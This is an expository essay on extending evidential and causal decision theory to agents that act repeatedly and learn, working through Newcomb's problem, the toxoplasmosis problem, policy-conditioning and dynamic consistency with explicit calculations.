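# Evidential decision theory for agents that act repeatedly and learn

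## Single choices and the model of an agent that acts repeatedly

Evidential decision theory (EDT) tells an agent to choose the act that would give it most reason to expect a good outcome if it learned that it had performed that act. The main rival, causal decision theory (CDT), tells the agent to choose the act with the best effects. Both theories rank acts by expected utility, the average utility of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities, and they disagree only about which probabilities to use. An act can be a good sign of something that it does nothing to bring about, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* calls such an act auspicious but not efficacious.

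Philosophers worked out causal and evidential decision theory for single choices. An agent that acts many times and learns from the results raises a further problem, because it also has beliefs about its own later acts. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015) extended both theories to such agents in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, and later work on learning agents builds on their definitions.

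### Conditioning and intervening

In the single-choice case an agent takes one action a, receives a percept e and obtains a utility u(e). A percept is whatever the agent receives after acting, including any reward. There is also a hidden state s, a fact that the agent cannot see and that may influence both the action and the percept. Everitt and colleagues draw these as a causal graph with three nodes and three arrows: from the state to the action, from the state to the percept, and from the action to the percept. The joint probability then splits into one factor for each node:

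P(s, a, e) = P(s) · P(a | s) · P(e | s, a)

The middle factor is the unusual one because it assigns a probability to the agent's own action. Leonard Savage's classical theory has no such factor. It starts from a function that takes an action and returns a probability for every percept. The graph does not determine this function, but EDT and CDT each provide one.

EDT uses ordinary conditional probability. P(s | a) is the probability of the hidden state s among the cases in which the agent does a, and Bayes' rule gives it as P(a | s)P(s) divided by the sum of the same product over all hidden states. The evidential rule picks the action with the highest value of

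Σₑ P(e | a) u(e), where P(e | a) = Σₛ P(e | s, a) P(s | a)

CDT uses an intervention, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl writes as do(a). To intervene on the action is to set it from outside, so that it carries no information about its causes. Formally, one deletes the factor P(a | s) and puts the chosen action wherever a appears in the other factors. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, describes the same operation in a model made of equations: delete the equation that would have determined the variable and write in a constant. The causal rule picks the action with the highest value of

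Σₑ P(e | do(a)) u(e), where P(e | do(a)) = Σₛ P(e | s, a) P(s)

The two formulas differ only in their weights on the hidden states, which are P(s | a) in EDT and P(s) in CDT. If the probability of each action is the same in every hidden state, the weights are equal and the two theories give the same advice.

The evidential and causal quantities also require different data. As MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023) point out in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, records of similar agents who faced the same choice are enough to estimate the evidential quantity. Estimating the causal quantity requires something like a randomised trial, in which an experimenter assigns the actions in a way that nobody in the situation could have foreseen.

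### Newcomb's problem

The best-known case of disagreement is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. A transparent box holds $1,000. An opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box or both boxes. A reliable predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and left it empty otherwise.

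In the version that Everitt and colleagues calculate, the hidden state is the content of the opaque box, full or empty with probability 0.5 each, and the predictor errs with probability ε = 0.01. An agent facing a full box therefore takes one box with probability 0.99, and an agent facing an empty box takes both with probability 0.99. By Bayes' rule the box is full with probability 0.99 given one-boxing and 0.01 given two-boxing. Conditioning on the action gives

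- one box: 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = 990,000
- both boxes: 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,001,000 = 11,000

Intervening leaves the probability of a full box at 0.5 whichever action the agent considers:

- one box: 0.5 × 1,000,000 + 0.5 × 0 = 500,000
- both boxes: 0.5 × 1,001,000 + 0.5 × 1,000 = 501,000

EDT takes one box and CDT takes both. (The paper gives the last figure as 500,500, but its own sum comes to 501,000, as does the output of the program that Leike and Everitt released with it.) CDT's margin of 1,000 in favor of taking both boxes does not depend on the prior, because taking both adds 1,000 whatever the opaque box contains.

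The evidential margin does depend on the predictor, but a predictor barely better than a coin flip is enough for the theories to recommend different choices. One-boxing has the higher conditional value whenever 1,000,000(1 − ε) exceeds 1,000 + 1,000,000ε, which means an error rate below 0.4995. The paper prints this threshold as 49.95, which is a percentage. *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal, 2026) gives the same condition as a required accuracy above 0.5005.

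Neal also notes that the calculation requires the accuracy figure to hold for this particular agent, given everything the agent knows about itself. Suppose a philosophy student knows that the predictor asked only about her field of study, and that nearly all philosophy students take both boxes. Before choosing, she can work out that the opaque box is empty. Her choice then gives her no further evidence about the box, so both theories tell her to take both boxes.

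Philosophers still disagree about the right answer after fifty-seven years of argument. In a 2009 survey that Everitt and colleagues cite, with 931 responses, 31.4% of philosophers favoured two boxes and 21.3% favoured one. One-boxers point out that they nearly always leave rich, while two-boxers reply that the money was either there or not before anyone chose. Neal sides with the two-boxers for any predictor that works from statistical patterns, which is the only kind that current technology could provide. Neal argues that a nearly perfect predictor would have to simulate the participant's thoughts, and that a participant who might be the simulation has a causal influence on what is in the box, so even CDT recommends taking one box.

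### The toxoplasmosis problem

EDT looks worse in a second example. A parasite makes its hosts fond of cats and also makes them ill. The agent must decide whether to pet a kitten, which is pleasant and has no effect on infection. Philosophers know this structure as the smoking lesion problem, in which a genetic lesion causes both a taste for smoking and cancer. Everitt and colleagues changed the story because smoking does cause cancer. A statistician would call the parasite a confounder, a common cause that makes two things correlate even if neither causes the other. Sjölander describes the lesion in the same way.

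Half of all agents have the parasite. Infected agents pet the kitten with probability 0.8 and healthy ones with probability 0.2. Petting is worth 1 and illness costs 10. Given petting, the probability of infection is 0.8; given restraint, it is 0.2. The evidential values are

- pet: 0.8 × (−9) + 0.2 × 1 = −7
- do not pet: 0.2 × (−10) + 0.8 × 0 = −2

With the probability of infection held at 0.5, the causal values are

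- pet: 0.5 × (−9) + 0.5 × 1 = −4
- do not pet: 0.5 × (−10) + 0.5 × 0 = −5

An EDT agent gives up the harmless pleasure of petting the kitten to avoid bad news, while a CDT agent pets it. A modest correlation is again enough to change the EDT agent's choice. If infected agents pet with probability p and healthy ones with probability 1 − p, EDT recommends against petting once p exceeds 0.55. Neal's condition also matters here, because an agent that has already noticed its fondness for cats might learn nothing more from petting.

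Everitt and colleagues hold that a decision theory should be judged by whether its followers win, meaning that they get the most utility. They count one-boxing and petting as the winning moves, and conclude that neither theory is the final answer. These verdicts rest on two different comparisons. One-boxers do better on average than two-boxers, but agents who leave the kitten alone also do better on average than agents who pet it. Petting wins only if the infection is held fixed, and holding the content of the box fixed would favour taking two boxes. This gives some support to Sjölander's complaint that writers in this debate often declare one theory superior without defining what it means for a theory to perform well.

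A defender of the two verdicts can answer that a predictor, unlike a parasite, responds to how an agent decides. The three-node graph cannot represent that difference, since both problems have the same arrows. Its arrow from the state to the action is also a little odd in Newcomb's problem, where changing the content of a closed box would not change the choice. MacDermott and colleagues fix this by adding a node for the agent's predisposition, which influences both the prediction and the choice. In a fuller version, the node represents the agent's decision rule, and the predictor's method depends on that rule.

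### Histories, policies and the environment model

At each step t, an agent that acts repeatedly takes an action aₜ and then receives a percept eₜ with utility u(eₜ). Its history is the sequence of actions and percepts so far. A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, after every possible history, including histories that may never occur. Everitt and colleagues consider only deterministic policies, which give a single action after each history. With two actions, two percepts and two steps, the agent might have to act after any of five histories (the empty one and four of length one), so there are 2⁵ = 32 deterministic policies.

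Everitt and colleagues give the agent a finite lifetime m. The agent cares only about the sum of its utilities up to step m, which keeps the sum from growing without limit. The end point is fixed because an agent that always looked the same number of steps ahead would add a new utility to the sum at each step, and that alone could lead it to abandon its plans.

The agent's beliefs take the form of an environment model μ, a probability distribution over hidden states, percepts and the agent's own actions. Writing hᵢ for the history before step i, the model is a product over all the steps so far:

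μ(s, history) = μ(s) · Πᵢ μ(aᵢ | s, hᵢ) · μ(eᵢ | s, hᵢ, aᵢ)

This model repeats the three-node graph over time. The hidden state is set once, at the start, and may influence every later action and percept. Each action and percept may influence everything after it. The factors μ(aᵢ | s, hᵢ) are the probabilities the agent assigns to its own actions, and together they make up its self-model. Everitt and colleagues take the self-model as given, while later authors let the agent learn it.

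The model is a belief, and the agent's actual behaviour need not match it. For example, the policy may be deterministic while the model assigns probability to several actions. Everitt and colleagues assume that the model is accurate in the respects that matter to the agent, so that any odd behaviour comes from the planning rather than from mistaken beliefs about the world.

### Dualistic and embedded agents

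Most work in artificial intelligence treats the agent as separate from its environment, and so has no use for a self-model. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, compare such a dualistic agent to a person playing a video game, who sees only the screen, acts only through the controller and never has to think about their own brain. An embedded agent is part of the world it models. Its actions affect that world and are also produced by it, so they can be evidence about it. Everitt and colleagues give the example of someone looking at cat pictures online, which is a way of putting off work and may also be a sign that the air in the room is bad.

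The standard ideal of a dualistic agent is AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. AIXI starts with every computable environment as a hypothesis and gives each a prior weight that falls exponentially with its complexity, the length of the shortest program that generates it. It updates these weights by Bayes' rule as percepts arrive, and chooses actions by planning ahead under the resulting mixture. AIXI is optimal in the sense that no other agent has a higher expected reward averaged over all computable environments with the prior weights, although another agent may do better in any particular environment (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026, *From AGI to ASI*). Because AIXI is incomputable, no computer can run it, and it falls outside its own class of hypotheses. It therefore cannot represent itself, or a second AIXI, as part of the world. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in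 Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) studies what happens when an agent applies the same kind of mixture to actions and percepts together.

The agents of Everitt and colleagues use a model that assigns probabilities to their own actions but does not include the program that selects those actions. If an agent plays against a copy of itself, the two choices must logically agree, but this kind of causal graph omits that link.

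### Why every action needs a positive probability

An agent with a self-model cannot compute P(e | a) for an action a that it is certain it will not take, because the denominator, P(a), is zero. Everitt and colleagues therefore require the model to give each available action a probability above zero in every hidden state and after every history possible in that state. This is why the predictor's error rate in their version of Newcomb's problem cannot be exactly zero.

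The single choice alone would not need so strong a condition. With ε = 0 the agent still takes one box half the time overall, so both conditional values exist. But if the agent can look into the box first and sees that it is empty, a model with ε = 0 makes one-boxing impossible, and the value of one-boxing is undefined. The condition has to hold within each hidden state because an observation can single out one of them. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) impose a similar requirement on agents that learn, which they call "grain of uncertainty". They note that an agent can easily meet it by giving some weight to the hypothesis that everything, including its own actions, happens uniformly at random.

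An agent can calculate the expected value conditional on any action to which it gives positive probability, but the result may not be sensible. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent that is confident it always takes the left-hand path, and believes it would go right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. Going right would therefore be strong evidence of damage, so the agent goes left and never learns what the right-hand path is like. Similarly, suppose an agent is choosing between a five-dollar and a ten-dollar bill, and believes it would take the ten only through a malfunction that costs it 100 dollars in repairs. The conditional value of taking the ten is −90 dollars, so the agent takes the five. As a partial remedy, Demski and Garrabrant discuss making the agent actually take every action now and then, so that experience can correct such beliefs.

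### Four ways to treat a later action

Extending the toxoplasmosis problem to two days shows what changes when an agent chooses more than once. Suppose a kitten arrives each day, the probabilities of petting are as before on both days, and no symptoms appear until the second day is over. After petting the first kitten, the agent assigns probability 0.8 to having the parasite. The probability it assigns to petting the second kitten rises from 0.5 to 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68.

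On the first morning, the agent can take the second day into account in several ways. It can use the 0.68 to predict what it will do then, as it would predict any other event. It can plan, by working out which action will look best when the time comes and assuming that it will take it. It can treat a whole policy of petting as evidence at once, which raises its probability of infection to 0.64/0.68, or about 0.94, before it has touched either animal. Or it can regard both actions as interventions, which leaves that probability at 0.5. The one-shot rules don't determine which of these to use, because a single choice involves no later actions. Extending EDT to an agent that acts repeatedly therefore requires deciding how the agent should treat its later actions.

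## Treating the next action as evidence or as an intervention

The simplest way to extend EDT and CDT to an agent that acts repeatedly is to apply the one-shot rule to the next action and plan the later ones. Everitt and colleagues define two theories that do this, sequential action-evidential decision theory (SAEDT) and sequential causal decision theory (SCDT). To predict the next percept, an SAEDT agent conditions on its next action, while an SCDT agent intervenes on it.

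### One step of each theory

Write h for the history so far, a for the action under consideration and e for the percept that comes next, so that hae is the history one step later. SAEDT gives the action the value

V(ha) = Σₑ μ(e | ha) · [u(e) + V(hae)]

and SCDT gives it the value

V(ha) = Σₑ μ(e | h, do(a)) · [u(e) + V(hae)]

The term V(hae) is the value of following the policy from the next step on, and it is zero once the agent's lifetime is over. To evaluate an action, the agent takes each percept that might follow, adds its utility to the value of the situation after it, and averages these sums, weighted by the percepts' probabilities.

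A policy satisfies either theory if, after each history, the action it prescribes has the highest value under that theory. The agent can find such a policy by working backwards from the last step. There is nothing left to plan at that step, so the agent makes a one-shot choice for each possible history. Once it knows what it would do at the last step, it can evaluate its actions at the step before, and so on back to the present. The resulting policy is time-consistent, meaning that at every later history the agent still judges the prescribed action to be best.

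The two-day version of the toxoplasmosis problem shows the last step of this procedure. Suppose the agent has petted the first kitten. That action is now part of the history, so both theories treat it as evidence and put the probability of infection at 0.8 before the second choice. The SAEDT agent also counts the second choice as evidence. Petting again would raise the probability to 0.94 and restraint would lower it to 0.5, so the values of what is still to come are

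- pet: 1 − 9.4 = −8.4
- do not pet: 0 − 5 = −5

The SCDT agent leaves the probability at 0.8 whichever action it considers:

- pet: 1 − 8 = −7
- do not pet: 0 − 8 = −8

SAEDT tells the agent to leave the second kitten alone, and SCDT tells it to pet.

### The belief about the hidden state

Proposition 10 of Everitt and colleagues makes this comparison general. It expands both predictions of the next percept over the hidden state:

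μ(e | ha) = Σₛ μ(s | ha) · μ(e | s, ha)

μ(e | h, do(a)) = Σₛ μ(s | h) · μ(e | s, ha)

The first line follows from ordinary probability theory. For the second, the intervention deletes the factor for the action a from the joint probability of state, history, action and percept, which leaves μ(s, h) · μ(e | s, ha). Summing over the states and dividing by μ(h) gives the second line. The divisor is μ(h) because intervening on an action does not change the probability of anything before it.

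As in a single choice, the two predictions differ only in their weights on the hidden states. SAEDT includes the action under consideration in its evidence about the state and SCDT leaves it out. By Bayes' rule the two weights stand in the relation

μ(s | ha) = μ(s | h) · μ(a | s, h) / μ(a | h)

The fraction is greater than one for states in which the agent is more likely than average to take the action. With only one hidden state, the fraction is always one, so the two theories make the same prediction. SCDT's weight μ(s | h) still depends on every action the agent has already taken, which causes problems when consequences are delayed.

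### SAEDT as ordinary planning

In reinforcement learning, an environment is usually a rule that takes a history and an action and gives a probability for each percept. It contains no probabilities for the actions. The SAEDT recursion uses the model μ only through the conditional probabilities μ(e | ha), which form such a rule. An SAEDT agent therefore makes the same choices as a dualistic agent that treats these probabilities as its environment and plans ahead in the ordinary way.

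Wyeth and Hutter write this conversion as a product. If the agent takes the actions a₁, a₂ and so on, the converted environment gives the percepts e₁, e₂ and so on the probability

μ(e₁ | a₁) · μ(e₂ | a₁e₁a₂) · …

with one factor for each step. Meulemans and colleagues build an environment from a joint distribution in the same way. Every conditional has to exist for this to work, which is one more reason to give each action a positive probability.

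In the converted environment for the one-shot toxoplasmosis problem, illness follows petting with probability 0.8 and follows restraint with probability 0.2. A dualistic agent that believed petting causes illness at those rates would plan in the same environment and make the same choice. SAEDT is distinctive only in how the agent arrives at its percept probabilities, so an existing planning algorithm can implement SAEDT unchanged.

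Wyeth and Hutter apply the conversion to a mixture of hypotheses about actions and percepts. The hypotheses then serve as the hidden state, and those that assigned a high probability to the action under consideration gain weight. Wyeth and Hutter therefore describe planning with the converted mixture as a kind of sequential action-evidential decision theory. They also call the rule somewhat short-sighted, because it predicts the next percept without considering what the agent intends to do later. Policy-evidential planning (SPEDT) adds those intentions to the evidence.

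SCDT is also ordinary planning, but in a different environment, where the percept probabilities are μ(e | h, do(a)). Working backwards therefore produces a time-consistent policy under either theory.

### What belongs in the hidden state

The conditional probabilities that SAEDT needs can be calculated from the probabilities of actions and percepts alone. SCDT's percept probabilities also depend on how the model divides its uncertainty between the hidden state, present from the start, and chance events that occur as percepts arise.

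Everitt and colleagues demonstrate this by merging all of a model's hidden states into one and adding up their probabilities. The merged model gives every history the same probability as before, so SAEDT's choices stay the same. SCDT's choices may change, because with only one hidden state the agent's action cannot be evidence about which state is the actual one, and SCDT's values become equal to SAEDT's. In the merged version of the one-shot toxoplasmosis problem, illness is a chance event with probability 0.8 after petting and 0.2 after restraint. SCDT's value for petting falls from −4 to −7 and its value for restraint rises from −5 to −2, so it now recommends leaving the kitten alone.

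A causal decision theorist can answer that the merged model is false because it implies that petting makes illness more likely, whereas in the story the parasite is present or absent before the agent acts. Everitt and colleagues require the factors of the model to follow the real causal order, and merging the hidden states violates that requirement. MacDermott and colleagues draw a distinction for single decisions that also applies here. EDT needs only a model of associations, the lowest of the three levels in Pearl's hierarchy of causal models, while CDT needs a model of interventions, the second level. Merging preserves all the associations but changes what the model implies about interventions.

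This answer does not settle where a modeller should put each uncertainty, and Everitt and colleagues consider it an open question whether there is a general principle. The placement matters only for uncertainty that is correlated with the agent's actions. For example, if a coin toss determines a percept and the agent's actions are independent of the toss, SCDT gives the same values whether the modeller puts the toss into the hidden state or treats it as chance later on.

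This distinction matters more for an agent that has to learn its model. If two models give every history the same probability, Bayesian updating never changes their relative probability. Suppose an SCDT agent is unsure whether petting causes the illness or only accompanies it. Its own actions and percepts will never settle the question, yet its choice depends on the answer, whereas an SAEDT agent's choice does not.

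### Intervening on a whole policy

On the evidential side, conditioning on the next action and conditioning on the whole policy give different theories. One might expect the same on the causal side, where the agent could intervene on its whole policy instead of its next action. Proposition 7 of Everitt and colleagues is that this makes no difference to the prediction of the next percept:

μ(e | h, do(π)) = μ(e | h, do(π(h)))

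Here do(π) sets every action from now until the end of the agent's lifetime according to the policy π, and do(π(h)) sets only the next one. We prove the equation by expanding the left side over the hidden state s. Each term is μ(s | h) times one factor for each future percept. Summing over the last percept turns its factor into one, and the same goes for the percept before it, until only the factor for the next percept remains. This is the formula for intervening on the next action alone, since an action set from outside tomorrow carries no information about today.

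The proposition concerns only the next percept, so it does not fully support the claims by Everitt and colleagues that there is only one sequential causal theory and that a causal agent does not treat its own actions as evidence at all. It lets one replace do(a) with do(π) inside the SCDT recursion without changing any value. But at each later step the recursion conditions on the actions already taken, and Everitt and colleagues themselves state that past actions are evidence for all of their agents.

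With two steps the difference is easy to write down. Setting both actions from outside gives the percepts e₁ and e₂ the joint probability

Σₛ μ(s) · μ(e₁ | s, a₁) · μ(e₂ | s, a₁e₁a₂)

whereas the SCDT recursion uses the product

[Σₛ μ(s) · μ(e₁ | s, a₁)] · [Σₛ μ(s | a₁e₁) · μ(e₂ | s, a₁e₁a₂)]

The weight μ(s | a₁e₁) in the second bracket is proportional to μ(s) · μ(a₁ | s) · μ(e₁ | s, a₁). Intervening on the first action removes the factor μ(a₁ | s). The two expressions can therefore differ unless the first action has the same probability in every hidden state, in which case they are equal.

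### The toxoplasmosis problem with a delay

A small change to the toxoplasmosis problem shows how much this can matter. Everitt and colleagues do not discuss the case, but its values follow directly from their definition of SCDT. The probabilities and utilities are the same as in the one-shot problem. At the first step, the agent chooses whether to pet the kitten, and petting gives it pleasure worth 1. It receives no sign of whether it has the parasite. At the second step, it makes a choice unrelated to the parasite, such as which of two chairs to sit in. Infected and healthy agents choose each chair with probability 0.5. The illness appears in infected agents only after this second choice.

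Working backwards, the SCDT agent begins with the second step. After petting, its history contains an action that infected agents take four times as often as healthy ones, so it puts the probability of infection at 0.8 and expects −8 from either chair. After restraint, the probability is 0.2 and it expects −2. Adding the utility of the first step gives

- pet: 1 − 8 = −7
- do not pet: 0 − 2 = −2

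These are the evidential values of the one-shot problem, and SCDT now tells the agent to leave the kitten alone. Petting has the same effects as before, and the agent has the same information when it decides. The only change is that the illness arrives one step later. Adding a step also changes SCDT's recommendation in Newcomb's problem. If the agent must choose a chair after taking the boxes but before opening them, SCDT values taking one box at 990,000 and taking both at 11,000, so it recommends taking one.

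The problem comes from the term V(hae), the forecast the agent will make at the next step. After petting, the agent should conclude from its own model that it is probably infected. The recursion includes the resulting low forecast in the value of petting at the first step, as if petting had caused the infection. The intervention therefore keeps the evidence out of the agent's prediction of the next percept, but not out of its predictions of all the later ones.

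The program by Leike and Everitt works in the same way, since its causal value function weights the hidden states in the second step by their probability given the first action and percept. None of the paper's three sequential examples shows the effect. In these examples the agent may first look into the opaque box, sign a contract or see a doctor, and each of these first actions has probability 0.5 in every hidden state. Only the last action is informative, and there are no later percepts whose predictions it could distort.

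In the two-day problem, where both actions are informative, SCDT advises the agent to leave the first kitten alone and pet the second, which neither EDT nor CDT would lead one to expect. On the second day the agent pets the kitten whatever it did before, because petting adds 1 at any fixed probability of infection. Petting the second kitten is worth −7 if the agent petted the first and −1 if it left the first alone. On the first day, petting therefore scores 1 − 7 = −6 and leaving the kitten alone scores 0 − 1 = −1.

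### Intervening on every action at once

An obvious repair is to evaluate a plan by setting all of its actions from outside together and averaging over the agent's present belief about the hidden state. In the delayed problem this holds the probability of infection at 0.5 throughout:

- pet: 1 − 5 = −4
- do not pet: 0 − 5 = −5

The agent pets again, as it should under causal decision theory, but it may no longer keep to its plan. Suppose that instead of the chairs, an agent that has petted the kitten is offered a cure that costs 6 and is certain to prevent the illness. As before, infected and healthy agents are equally likely to accept. The value of each plan depends on the probability of infection as follows.

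| Plan | Infection 0.2 | Infection 0.5 | Infection 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not pet | −2 | −5 | −8 |
| Pet and refuse the cure | −1 | −4 | −7 |
| Pet and buy the cure | −5 | −5 | −5 |

Before the agent acts, the probability is 0.5, so the cure is worth 0.5 × 10 = 5. This is less than its price, so the best plan is to pet the kitten and refuse the cure. After petting, the agent conditions on its action and the probability rises to 0.8. The cure is now worth 8, so the agent buys it. Its only new evidence is its own action, which it had already planned, yet it ends up with −5 instead of the −4 it expected from its plan. An agent following SCDT, as Everitt and colleagues define it, avoids this reversal, but only by choosing as an evidential agent would. It compares −5 for petting and then buying the cure with −2 for not petting, and does not pet.

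An agent might instead foresee the purchase and take it into account. At a price of 6, this agent is indifferent, because petting the kitten and then buying the cure is worth −5 in advance, the same as leaving the kitten alone. At a price of 7, it would still buy the cure after petting, but petting and then buying is worth −6 in advance. It therefore leaves the kitten alone to avoid later paying 7 for a cure it now values at 5.

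Wolfgang Schwarz's *More troublesome sequential choices* discusses a case from Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer in which an agent also pays to avoid its own later choice. The agent can pay $0.20 to avoid an offer. If it doesn't pay, it can buy one of two boxes for $1, and a reliable predictor has put $3 in each box it expected the agent not to buy. On Oesterheld and Conitzer's reading of CDT, the agent would buy a box it had thought itself unlikely to buy, and would probably find it empty. Because it foresees this, it pays the $0.20, which is a certain loss. An EDT agent would neither pay the $0.20 nor buy a box. Schwarz rejects Oesterheld and Conitzer's reading because he thinks a causal agent should act on the beliefs it has when it chooses, not those it had before it started deliberating.

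### Never treating one's own actions as evidence

A more thorough repair is to treat past actions as interventions too. There is reason to expect consistency from this, because people who decide with causal models are dynamically consistent over a sequence of interventions, according to *Subjective Causality* (2024), a study of how to recover a causal model from a decision maker's preferences. *A Bayesian Rule for Adaptive Control based on Causal Interventions* (2009) gives the rule for updating. The weight of a hypothesis after a history is its prior weight times the probabilities it gave to the percepts, rescaled so that the weights sum to one. The probabilities it gave to the actions do not affect the weight. Wyeth and Hutter mention a mixture whose weights follow the same rule, and remark that it evaluates its hypotheses by the standards of CDT. *Shaking the foundations* (2021) prescribes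 the rule for sequence models that act on their own outputs.

In the problem with the cure, this agent still puts the probability of infection at 0.5 after petting the kitten. It values the cure at 5 and refuses it, as planned. Its choices are causal and consistent however long the delay is.

*Generalized Thompson Sampling for Sequential Decision-Making and Causal Inference* (2013) justifies treating actions as interventions on the grounds that an agent sets its own actions, so they give it no information about the environment. The toxoplasmosis model contradicts this premise, because it makes infected agents more likely to pet. If the model is right about this agent, 80% of the agents that pet are infected. Those that then refuse the cure average −7 and those that buy it get −5, so ignoring the evidence lowers the average payoff by 2. The model could be wrong, however. If infected and healthy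 agents all follow the same theory, and it tells them to pet, then petting reveals nothing about who is infected and the correct probability of infection is 0.5. But then the self-model was wrong from the start, and Everitt and colleagues assume that it is accurate. In any case, an agent that never conditions on its actions makes no use of its self-model and plans exactly as a dualistic agent would.

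### Plans that stay best once the agent adopts them

Philosophers have debated similar reversals in causal decision theory. One example is Arif Ahmed's Psycho Insurance, which Schwarz's *A dutch book against CDT?* examines in detail. An agent can press a button, which costs $1 if a reliable predictor expected the agent to press it and pays $1 if the predictor did not. Before learning the outcome, the agent can bet that the prediction was accurate, which wins $0.50 if it was and loses $1.50 if it was not.

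If an agent compares whole plans and holds the prediction fixed, its best plan never includes betting. Pressing and betting loses $0.50 for certain, while doing neither costs nothing. Betting without pressing always brings $0.50 less than pressing without betting. Yet once the agent has pressed or not pressed, it is confident that the predictor foresaw this, and it takes the bet, which guarantees a loss if it pressed. As with the kitten, the agent's first action becomes evidence after it has planned but before it makes its second choice.

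Schwarz replies that as the agent comes to favour an action during deliberation, it should also come to believe that the predictor foresaw that action. A causal agent may then adopt only a plan that is best by the beliefs it would have on adopting it. No plan in Psycho Insurance meets this condition, so CDT does not first recommend a plan without the bet and then recommend betting. If the agent makes the two choices one at a time, Schwarz's preferred version of CDT recommends not pressing and then betting, which earns $0.50.

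In the problem with the cure, the only plan that passes the same test is to pet the kitten and buy the cure. An agent that adopts a plan of petting should put the probability of infection at 0.8, and the last column of the table shows that petting and buying the cure is best at that probability. Petting and refusing the cure therefore fails. An agent that adopts a plan of restraint should put the probability at 0.2, where petting and refusing is best, so restraint fails too. The agent that plans to pet and buy has no reason to depart from its plan later. It treats the whole plan as evidence about its hidden state, but compares the alternatives as a causal agent does, with the state held fixed.

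Schwarz proves in *More on dynamic consistency in CDT* that this works more generally. If a plan is best given that the agent adopts it, the rest of the plan is still best after the agent has carried out the first part, provided that no new information about the world arrives in between. The proof does not settle what to do when several options pass this test. Schwarz describes a predictor that wires two buttons according to its forecast of what the agent will do. At the outset, the only plan that passes is to press both buttons, which pays $10. After the first press, two options pass: pressing the second button, which pays $10, and leaving it alone, which pays $12. An agent that always takes the better of the options that pass will leave the second button alone, and so abandon the only plan that passed at the outset.

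## Treating the whole future policy as evidence

If an agent plans to leave kittens alone, that plan is evidence about the agent beyond what its next action provides. Everitt and colleagues therefore define a second evidential theory, sequential policy-evidential decision theory (SPEDT), in which the agent conditions on everything it plans to do for the rest of its lifetime. They describe an SAEDT agent as updating on "what I do next" and an SPEDT agent as updating on "the kind of agent I am".

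### Agreement with a policy

A policy is a rule, and the environment model contains only hidden states, actions and percepts. To condition on a policy, the agent first has to turn it into an event with a probability. Everitt and colleagues use the event that the agent's actions agree with the policy π at every step from the present one, t, to the last one, m:

aᵢ = π(hᵢ) for every i from t to m

Here hᵢ is the history before step i. Agreement depends only on what π prescribes along the history that actually occurs.

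Write A(h) for the probability, given the history h, that all the remaining actions agree with π. It is 1 when no steps remain, and the agent can work backwards from there:

A(h) = μ(π(h) | h) · Σₑ μ(e | hπ(h)) · A(hπ(h)e)

Since the model gives every action a positive probability, agreement over a finite number of steps has a positive probability too. SPEDT then gives an action the value

V(ha) = Σₑ μ(e | ha, π) · [u(e) + V(hae)]

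This is the SAEDT recursion with one change. The agent predicts the next percept by conditioning on the action a and also on agreement with π at all the steps after this one. By Bayes' rule,

μ(e | ha, π) = μ(e | ha) · A(hae) / Σₓ μ(x | ha) · A(hax)

where x runs over the possible percepts. A percept gains weight if the agent is comparatively likely to act as the policy prescribes after receiving it. The two evidential theories differ only in this reweighting. At the last step there is nothing left to agree with, and they coincide.

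As before, a policy satisfies the theory if, after each history, the action it prescribes has the highest value when the rest of the policy is held fixed.

### Expected utility given the policy

SPEDT's recursion looks more complicated than SAEDT's, but its result is simpler to describe. With two steps, the probability it uses for the percepts e₁ and e₂ is

μ(e₁ | π) · μ(e₂ | a₁e₁, π)

By the second step the agent has already taken the action a₁ that the policy prescribed, so agreeing with the policy from then on is the same as agreeing with it from the start. The second factor therefore equals μ(e₂ | e₁, π). The product is μ(e₁, e₂ | π) by the chain rule of probability, and the same argument works for any number of steps. The value of a policy under SPEDT is the expected sum of utilities, conditional on the agent's actions agreeing with the policy.

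SAEDT uses the product

μ(e₁ | a₁) · μ(e₂ | a₁e₁a₂)

in which the first factor takes account of one action and the second of two. These factors do not in general multiply out to the model's probability of the percepts given any single event. They give the probability of the percepts in the converted environment.

The two products are equal when the agent can predict the first percept with certainty, because no other percept then has any probability to lose. This happens in the two-day toxoplasmosis problem, where no symptoms appear until the end. Under both theories, the probability of infection after two days of restraint is 0.04/0.68, or about 0.06, and the value of that policy is about −0.6. The theories can differ only if the agent receives a percept it cannot predict with certainty and then makes a choice whose probabilities depend on that percept.

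That difference need not have anything to do with a hidden state. Proposition 10 of Everitt and colleagues also covers SPEDT:

μ(e | h, π) = Σₛ μ(s | h, π) · μ(e | s, h, π)

The policy appears in both factors, so it changes the agent's belief about the hidden state and the probability of the next percept within each state. Merging all the hidden states into one makes SCDT agree with SAEDT but doesn't change SPEDT's values, so SPEDT can still disagree with both.

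An SPEDT agent also cannot pass its percept probabilities to an ordinary planning algorithm, as an SAEDT agent can. In an ordinary environment, the probability of each percept depends only on what has happened so far, while SPEDT's probabilities also depend on the policy being evaluated. Wyeth and Hutter mention a related difficulty with an alternative mixture in Hutter's 2005 book, which they say can be read as an attempt to condition on intended later actions. They have an unpublished result that this mixture violates a condition on environments, roughly that later actions must not raise the probability of earlier percepts.

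### Long and endless lifetimes

The definition requires a finite lifetime, because conditioning on a policy with probability zero would mean dividing by zero. Suppose the agent picks one of two chairs each day, with probability 0.5 for each. Any particular twenty-day plan then has a probability of less than one in a million, and any particular infinite plan has probability zero. Everitt and colleagues note that policies with an infinite lifetime typically have probability zero.

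*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) raises the same objection to conditioning on single actions. Giving every action a positive probability answers the objection for single actions, but not for endless policies, because the product of infinitely many factors below one can be zero. The product stays positive only if the self-model becomes confident of the policy quickly enough that the probabilities it assigns to departing from the policy have a finite sum.

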